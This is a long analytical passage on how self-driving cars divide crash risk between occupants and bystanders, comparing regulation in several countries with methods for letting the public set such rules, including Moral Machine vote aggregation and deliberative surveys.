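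Dutch officials assessing automated lane-keeping systems are considering a more concrete standard, according to the UK government. They would define a careful driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. That is easier to check than "careful", but examiners mark whether a driver leaves enough room and do not need to calculate whose risk counts for more.

China's science ministry issued ethical guidelines in July 2025. In the China Daily report *New guidelines pave the way for ethical automated driving*, Li (2025) writes that they put human life first, both inside and outside the vehicle, and call on systems to minimise harm when an accident is unavoidable. The Reuters reporters Zhang and Woo instead wrote that developers must "prioritise user safety". The two summaries would allow very different cars. Li's is more specific about who must be protected,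 but neither includes a number that a manufacturer could program.

China's industry ministry is speeding up work on mandatory standards for cars that drive themselves but may need a human to take over, and for cars that need no human within set conditions, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). China also led the drafting of the core contents of the UN regulation on automated driving systems.

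The United States has been moving to remove requirements for automated cars. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports that in June 2026 the transport department proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars. In July the head of NHTSA, the safety regulator, questioned whether driverless cars need manual controls, according to Popa's *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars* (2026). Popa contrasts this with a new European requirement for a camera that watches the driver's face, but the contrast is weakened because the European rule concerns cars that have drivers.

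Removing the brake pedal takes away the passenger's last means of overruling the software, though the pedal has little to do with how the software divides risk. Kirchmair found in 2023 that neither federal nor state law in America dealt with dilemmas, in which every option will hurt someone. Arizona, for example, requires a car to reach a condition that reduces the risk of a crash if its automated system fails, but that doesn't help in a dilemma. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* asked for opinions on the draft UN rules, partly to inform possible action in the United States.

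### What makers still decide

| Rules | Position in early December 2026 | Main requirement | Left largely to makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | In force | People outside must not come second to occupants | Whether numbers count, and how far below 1 to set w |
| European Union | In force | The same, with attention to vulnerability | The same, and the first definition of acceptable risk |
| Britain | Principles in draft | Careful and competent driving | How to divide risk within that standard |
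| United Nations | Adopted, not yet in effect everywhere | At least as safe as a competent and careful driver | How to define and prove it |
| China | Guidelines issued, binding standards in preparation | Protect life and minimise harm | What that means in code |
| United States | Some vehicle rules being relaxed | Traffic law and vehicle standards | Nearly all of the ethical setting |

Competition can still influence everything in the last column. If buyers want protection, makers in Germany have a reason to raise w as far as the law allows. In emergencies that might be harmless or even useful, because selfish buyers would push w up to the legal limit of 1, the value that minimises total harm.

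The Mercedes rule and its European equivalent apply when danger to somebody's life is unavoidable, which is rarely the case in ordinary driving. A car behind a cyclist on a narrow road can usually wait. If it overtakes and leaves little room, a lawyer could argue that the danger was avoidable and that the rule never applied. The rules may therefore not limit the choice between manoeuvres A and B, which millions of cars face every day.

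Traffic law fills part of this gap. German drivers must leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres when overtaking in towns and 2 metres elsewhere, and European rules require automated cars to obey local traffic law. A minimum distance restricts the ethical setting, and police, testers and cyclists can measure it without having to find w inside a neural network. Makers cannot sell a car that saves time by passing cyclists at 1.2 metres, but they still choose how fast it passes and how much extra room it leaves.

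Kirchmair argues that laws for self-driving cars need numbers, because programmers cannot work from general principles as human drivers do. That is true of principles such as "appropriate distance". Writing a number for w itself into law would be harder, since a maker could comply on paper while its car's behaviour implied a different value. Limits on distance and speed, with separate injury figures for people inside and outside the car, would be easier to enforce.

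Regulators are reluctant to fix such numbers, even for parking. EU law had limited driverless vehicles to 1,500 registrations a year for each type. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted that limit for cars that park themselves. It caps their speed at 30 km/h but leaves the manufacturer to specify the distance its car keeps from people and objects. The approval authority decides what counts as passing the tests, so it could reject a distance that was too short.

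### Would the public accept it?

Bonnefon's American respondents disliked the idea of a law requiring cars to sacrifice their passengers, and the German commission shared some of their unease. It described a driver on a hillside road who must go over a cliff or risk killing children playing ahead. A human driver can decide to accept death, but a program would make that decision for them, and the commission feared a state that prescribed the "correct" choice.

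None of the rules described above expressly requires a car to kill its passenger. The objection has some force, because a maximum w of 1 means the car will sometimes put others ahead of its passenger. But a law that forbids a car to count its passenger for more than a pedestrian is easier to defend than one that requires it to kill its passenger. Real cars also choose between risks rather than certain deaths, which people may find easier to accept, as Krügel and Uhl's survey suggested.

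The public sometimes favours stricter rules than the state sets. Most people in the surveys wanted cars to save the greater number, which German law does not require. The UK government cites British research which found that a standard above careful and competent driving could significantly increase support for automated cars. A government that keeps the lower standard may be giving more weight to developers' concerns than to the public's.

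### Industry influence

Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control of the officials meant to restrain it. The German commission included a member of Daimler's management board, Volkswagen's head of research and development, and the president of the German motorists' club, but nobody who led an organisation for pedestrians or cyclists. In Britain, industry respondents argued that a higher standard was unrealistic and impossible to measure, and the government used the measurement argument in its own reasoning.

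Officials who exclude engineers will write rules that no car can follow, and companies can influence the rules without controlling them. A manager at Mercedes-Benz, which Daimler owned, had just seemed to promise to save the people in the car. The commission still ruled that travellers must not sacrifice uninvolved people, and the government later wrote a rule against exactly the approach the manager had described.

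Influence over details is more worrying, because few outsiders read them. A maker that lost the argument about passengers could still get most of what it wanted by proposing a short following distance as acceptable. As a partial remedy, the commission suggested that an independent body review the guidance for programming cars and that the guidance be public. Seats for cyclists and pedestrians would help too. If the state stays out, makers decide these details without having to persuade anybody.

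### Rules that age

The UN draft took roughly ten years to finalise, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), while a carmaker can change its software overnight. Europe's 2026 amendment dealt with parking and left the provisions on dividing risk unchanged.

A general standard lasts longer than a technical one. "At least as safe as a careful driver" makes sense whether a car uses written rules or a neural network. The duty to monitor cars after sale also gives officials new evidence without a new law. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the motoring federation FIA, describes the UN rules as the start of a framework that will need refinement. A follow-up group was due to meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

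But the generality that keeps a standard up to date also leaves more decisions to makers. One answer is to put the principle, such as the ban on favouring occupants, in the law and let a regulator publish the distances and speeds and revise them every year or two. The regulator could then correct a bad number quickly, though the industry could also lobby more easily for a worse one.

### One car, many countries

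Legal traditions differ even within Europe. Germany's constitution expressly protects human dignity, while Austria's has no comparable general guarantee, so a program that saves the greater number might be lawful in Austria but legally doubtful in Germany. European human rights law may leave each state some freedom to choose. "The Moral Machine experiment" found that moral views also differ between countries, though they differ little on whether to spare pedestrians or passengers.

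Makers worry about having to satisfy many sets of rules, but different settings cost them less than different engines or bodywork. A car already has to track its location to obey the local speed limit, and it could load a different maximum w or passing distance at the border. The UN guidance proposal also calls for makers to allow for national circumstances.

Countries can share a minimum standard and add stricter rules of their own, as Sweden tried to do when it objected to Tesla's speeding feature. But small countries may end up accepting whatever a large market has approved, because carmakers may not adapt a car for a few thousand customers. A shared ban on ranking bystanders' safety below passengers' would protect people in those countries without requiring everyone to agree on whether a car should sacrifice one person to save two.

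## Could the public set the rule directly?

Fourteen experts drafted Germany's ethical rules for self-driving cars. Paulo and colleagues quote the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon, who saw nothing wrong with trusting specialists but thought it "unfortunate that citizens were not given an opportunity to voice their preferences", especially where the specialists disagreed.

There are three main ways to let the public set the rule. A government could collect many people's separate judgments and combine them with a formula. It could bring together a small group that resembles the population, let its members hear evidence and argue, and ask them for a recommendation. Or a parliament could legislate as usual, using surveys as part of its evidence.

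### Adding up millions of answers

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a system that combines separate judgments. It works in four steps:

1. Collect choices. On the Moral Machine website, 1,303,778 people had made 18,254,285 choices between two outcomes of a crash.
2. Learn each person's preferences. The system describes every outcome by 23 features, such as whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally and how many there are. It then finds the weights on those features that best explain the person's choices.
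3. Average the weights across everybody, which produces one set of weights for the whole group.
4. Decide new cases. In an emergency, the car would score each possible outcome with the average weights and choose the one with the highest score.

The car would take the last step only if it had no technical way to avoid the crash and the law did not specify what it should do.

For a person with weights β, an outcome with features x has the score β · x, the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. The chance that this person prefers x to another outcome z is Φ(β · x − β · z), where Φ is a standard function, based on the bell curve, that turns a lead in score into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 84% and a lead of 2 gives 98%. The more consistently someone saves the larger group, therefore, the larger their weight on group size.

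Averaging the individual models into one makes the system fast enough for a car, which could not run a million models in a split second. In 3,000 test cases, the averaged model picked the same outcome as a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten.

These figures compare one set of models with another, so they don't show that the people themselves would have agreed. The Moral Machine gave the system only about 14 choices per person. In a simulation with invented voters, the system picked the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 choices per voter and 92.4% with 100. Noothigattu and colleagues point to later work that improves the individual models by assuming that people have similar preferences.

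### When majorities go round in circles

Voting has an older problem, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Imagine a car that can't stop and must hit a wall, a van or a cyclist. Three voters score the options, with higher numbers for outcomes they find more acceptable:

| | Wall | Van | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Cem | 1 | 0 | 3 |
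| Average | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.33 |

Ana and Cem prefer the wall to the van. Ana and Ben prefer the van to the cyclist. Ben and Cem prefer the cyclist to the wall. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority has no favourite. If the voters compare two options and then compare the winner with the third, whoever chooses the order can choose the final winner. The cyclist wins if the first vote is between the wall and the van, and the wall wins if the first vote is between the van and the cyclist.

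The averages can't form a cycle like this, because each option has a single average and at least one option must have the highest. The system would hit the van. But Ana and Cem would still rather it hit the wall, so the cycle remains even though the averages don't show it.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that nearly all the usual voting rules choose the same winner when they are applied to the averaged model. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) extends this result to a wider family of models. Designers therefore don't need to argue about which of these rules to use. The result is less reassuring for real voters, because the votes in that last step come from the averaged model, which no longer contains the individual preferences of Ana, Ben and Cem.

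### What happens to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined how averaging treats a minority. They imagined two groups, with no disagreement inside either. By their formula, a minority of 30% would win about 26% of the disputes if the groups disagreed on half of all cases, but only about 13% if they disagreed on five-sixths. It would win none if each case were put to a separate majority vote, so averaging is still more generous to the minority.

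That holds only if people answer honestly. Suppose the system sets w, the weight on an occupant's risk, by averaging three people's answers. Two want 1 and the third wants 2. If all three answer honestly, w is 1.33, and the car in the earlier cyclist case performs manoeuvre B, which is safer for the cyclist. If the third person says 4 instead, w becomes 2, as that person wanted, and the car performs A.

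The other two could exaggerate in the opposite direction. Feffer and colleagues show that a majority can always find an answer that cancels out the minority's. In their model, either the two groups never settle on stable answers or the majority wins every dispute.

Using the middle answer would remove the temptation, since it stays at 1 whether the third person says 2 or 4, but then the third person has no influence. Another method is to follow the answer of one voter picked at random. Nobody gains by lying, and a 30% minority wins 30% of disputes, but the lottery could make two identical cars treat the same cyclist differently.

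*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tests a further remedy on the Moral Machine data. It builds a model for each country, treats the models' answers as votes and counts them with rules designed to give groups proportionate influence across many decisions. The results suggest that a single model trained on everyone's answers leans towards majority opinion, though the experiment was small.

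### Should opinion become law?

The philosopher John Harris called the Moral Machine "useless". He compared it to settling whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they prefer, and complained that it collected thoughtless responses to a kind of computer game.

Paulo and colleagues accept that majorities can be wrong, but reply that moral philosophers can be too. Philosophers' judgments also shift with the wording and order of questions. Harris had objected that people's preferences must not violate the law. Paulo and colleagues answer that democracies change their laws, partly in response to what people want, as long as they respect constitutional rights. But they would not let every majority decide. For example, they would not accept a vote to save the old before the young in a population that is 70% elderly, because the majority would be using its numbers against an identifiable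 minority.

A vote on w could have the same fault. If motorists outnumber people who never drive, they could vote for a w of 2 and shift risk onto non-drivers, as they might by buying protective cars. The surveys described earlier suggest that most people answering as onlookers would not vote this way, but people who imagined themselves as passengers were less willing to sacrifice the passenger.

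Paulo and Kirchmair (2025), in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, make a fuller case for listening to the public. Hölzer, who reviewed the book, reports that they want a "broad public debate" about how to divide risk. They argue that a theory of justice should offer practical guidance to the people who must live by it. Their rules would have cars reduce risk, put people before property and animals, ignore personal characteristics, save the greater number, obey traffic law, and avoid active interference and deliberate killing as far as possible. Some of these rules conflict, since a car may have to swerve into one person to save two.

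The evidence on saving the greater number is also in dispute. According to Paulo and colleagues, most people in Bigman and Gray's reworded survey still preferred saving the larger group to treating both groups equally. Hölzer believes the study's supplementary data show the reverse. Paulo and colleagues' reading fits the rest of the study better. The rewording made equal treatment less popular when people compared ages, so it would be odd if it had doubled the popularity of equal treatment when they compared numbers.

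### Screening out prejudice

*Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) argues that lawmakers should ignore some preferences, however strong they are. Many people in smaller studies favoured compatriots over foreigners, and some discriminated by race, class or disability. The Moral Machine did not include ethnicity, but a survey that did might well show that people prefer to save their own group.

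One method begins with data on public attitudes and removes answers that reflect prejudice or a badly designed question. It then compares the remaining answers with moral theories that philosophers take seriously. The better a policy fits both, the more support it has, and public opinion counts for more where the theories reasonably disagree.

Paulo and Kirchmair add human rights as a tie-breaker, and Hölzer describes how this works for age. Moral Machine users favoured the young, but most of Bigman and Gray's respondents preferred equal treatment. Moral theories also disagree. A utilitarian may favour younger people because they have more years to live, while a follower of Kant would refuse to rank people by age. Most legal systems forbid age discrimination, so under this approach the car should ignore age.

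Hölzer objects that the method doesn't say how to balance opinion against theory, and that human rights may rule out some policies without settling which of the rest to choose. This leaves a gap in setting w, because a right to equal treatment would rule out a w of 2 but would be harder to use to choose between 1 and 0.8.

Whoever does the screening has a lot of power. Savulescu and colleagues expect policymakers to be better informed than most people, but warn that they might pick the theories or experts that match their own biases. An official could dismiss an inconvenient majority as prejudiced. In the voting system, the designers do some of the screening when they choose the features, because the car can't favour executives if the system has no feature for profession. Noothigattu and colleagues themselves question whether gender and profession should count.

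Dividing the work would be safer. Parliament could list the forbidden grounds before anyone sees the survey results, independent researchers could test the questions, and courts could hear complaints from people who think the final rule discriminates against them. The survey could also ask people to choose without knowing whether they would be in the car or on the road. This would reduce the influence of self-interest, which a ban on prejudice does not address.

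### What the public can usefully decide

The reviewer Hölzer mainly objects that people are voting on cars that don't exist. Hölzer imagines an engineer, Technico, joining the debate between the book's two fictional professors. Technico points out that children are harder for sensors to detect because they are small, and that training data may contain too few examples of some groups. Engineers can reduce these differences in detection but can't always remove them. If the public votes for equal treatment, someone still has to decide how much unequal detection to tolerate.

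Existing rules may also block what the public wants. Hölzer cites a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which covers cars whose driver must be ready to take over. A car may swerve to avoid a crash only under three conditions:

- Swerving is at least as safe as braking for the people in the car and for other road users.
- It does not cause a collision with anyone in the car's new path.
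- It does not force another vehicle to brake so hard that its driver can't cope.

The second condition would stop such a car from swerving into one pedestrian to save two, even if most of the public wanted it to.

Hölzer concludes that policymakers should rely only on studies that reflect what cars can do. That is a good reason to change the survey questions, but a weaker reason to leave the public out. People don't need to understand sensors to say how long they would wait behind a cyclist to pass with 1.5 metres of clearance. They have more experience of that than of runaway cars, and a regulator could write their answer into a rule. The Moral Machine data can't provide that answer because they contain no probabilities or degrees of injury.

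### Living with disagreement

Even well-designed questions will not make everyone agree. *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy* (Himmelreich, 2020) uses the example of turning left across oncoming traffic, where cars drive on the right. Each turn carries little risk, and driving around the block is safer but slower. This becomes a public question when a whole fleet makes the turn. Suppose, using invented figures, that each turn saves 40 seconds and has a one-in-50-million chance of seriously injuring someone. A fleet that makes ten million such turns a day would save about 111,000 hours a day and seriously injure someone every five days on average.

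Sensible people could disagree about whether that is worth it. Himmelreich thinks neither moral theory nor survey data can settle the matter. Whether any one theory is correct is an open question, and people should have some freedom to act on their own beliefs even if they are mistaken. A survey can measure disagreement, but it can't determine whether a majority may force its view on everyone else, because that is itself a moral question.

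The question is therefore political. Himmelreich says a good answer should respect reasonable disagreement, leave room for individual choice, and come from someone with the authority to decide. We could all agree that eating meat is wrong, for instance, and still deny that a private company has the authority to regulate it.

This supports a procedure more than a particular value of w. Passengers could set some of the car's driving parameters. Companies would have to open up decisions that affect people's safety, liberty or opportunity, through regulation, talks with those affected or public deliberation. These two kinds of decisions are hard to separate. For example, a passenger who chooses a quicker route with a left turn also puts the people in the oncoming car at risk.

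The philosopher Geoff Keeling worries that treating the question as political could make any popular answer acceptable. If a society agreed on an immoral rule, there would still be a moral reason to reject it. In *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, Brändle and Schmidt (2021) look for a middle position in John Rawls's later work. Citizens of a free society follow different religions and philosophies, so on this view a law that affects their basic rights should rest on moral commitments that all reasonable citizens share, not on any single religion or philosophy. Rawls called this shared basis an overlapping consensus. The law should also fit these commitments together into a consistent whole.

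On this view, a law needs a better justification than the claim that utilitarianism is true or that most people chose the rule in an online poll. A ban on giving bystanders less weight than passengers is more likely to pass the test, since people with very different beliefs accept that everyone has an equal right to life. A duty to save the greater number is less likely to pass, because many German lawyers think it violates human dignity.

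Brändle and Schmidt allow that the justified rule may depend on how much agreement there is in a particular society. They also raise the prior question of whether a society should permit self-driving cars at all. Buyers can't decide that for everyone, since a person who refuses to buy one will still meet them on the road.

### When people were asked

In *Self-driving but guided by people*, Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023) tried to find out what British people wanted from a self-driving city bus. They surveyed more than 2,000 people and held two workshops, with advice from a panel of experts. They aimed to help write "ethical goal functions", mathematical descriptions of how society expects a machine to behave, and to give these democratic legitimacy by consulting the communities that would live with the vehicles.

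Safety, legality and trust mattered most to participants among eight values, and cost mattered least. Reed and colleagues drew up "ethical red lines" that had broad support. Under these, self-driving vehicles should make roads safer, operate within a clear legal framework and protect all road users equally. They should not take risks to save time or money. They may share data with insurers and the police if they do so openly and respect privacy law.

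Equal protection corresponds to a w of 1. The red line against taking risks to save time is less useful, because a bus can't run without taking some risk to save time, so someone still has to decide how much is too much.

Workshop participants and survey respondents also disagreed. The workshop participants strongly favoured always obeying the rules of the road, while the survey respondents thought a vehicle should break a rule if that would prevent an injury. The difference may come from discussion in the workshops, how people understood the scenario or who took part. Reed and colleagues proposed investigating this further with simulations in which people watch vehicles and say which behaviour they find acceptable. The project could not make manufacturers adopt its red lines.

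The voting method has had a more practical trial outside driving. Noothigattu and colleagues describe its use with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that decides which organisations receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many of them answered up to 100 questions, and models of these voters predicted their choices about 90% of the time. The voters knew the work and would be affected by the results, which is hard to reproduce with a million visitors to a website.

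AI companies have asked the public about chatbots too. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. The organisers favoured proposals that had support from groups with different opinions, which gives a minority more protection than a majority vote does. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting rules. It kept its own rules for the models it sold, but in 2024 it added a principle about respecting disability rights that came from the exercise.

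In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to judge how its models should answer contested questions, and then changed some of its written rules. So public input has altered products, though only slightly. In both exercises, the company chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt, which made the public's input much weaker than a binding vote.

### Voting compared with buying

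| | Who counts | How strength of feeling registers | How errors come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying | People who can afford the product | By how much they will pay | Customers notice a problem and switch |
| Combining answers | Whoever takes part | By how consistently they answer | Researchers collect new answers |
| Deliberating group | Members chosen to resemble the public | By how well they persuade others | Members question the evidence |
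| Legislation | Voters, through their representatives | By campaigning and lobbying | Courts, inquiries and elections |

All three public methods can include bystanders, but none does so automatically. Children can't vote, though they are among the pedestrians at most risk. A randomly selected deliberating group can also miss people. If 3% of a city's residents cycle to work, a group of 100 has about a 5% chance of including none of them. Organisers can reserve places for cyclists, but then they are deciding whose experience matters.

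What people buy depends on how strongly they feel, but also on how much money they have. A vote, by contrast, counts once however much the voter cares. Suppose 51 motorists would each pay £1 a year to be allowed to pass cyclists more closely, and 49 cyclists would each pay £100 to prevent it. The motorists win the vote, although they gain £51 in total and the cyclists lose £4,900. The car market would not help the cyclists either, because they aren't the ones buying the cars. Discussion might help them, if hearing what a close pass feels like persuades two motorists to change sides.

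The averaging system infers how strongly people hold a preference from how consistently they choose. A person who always chooses to save pedestrians gets larger weights, and so more influence on the average, than one who usually does. This doesn't favour the rich, but it may give stubborn people more influence than those who see merit on both sides.

Buyers who notice a mistake can choose a different robotaxi the next day, while changing a law may take years. But the mistakes that matter most here are injuries to cyclists and pedestrians, and a satisfied passenger may never hear of them. Voters may not hear of them either unless the law requires companies to publish injuries to people outside the car separately from injuries to passengers. With those figures, cyclists could ask for a new vote or a new law, even if they had never bought a car.
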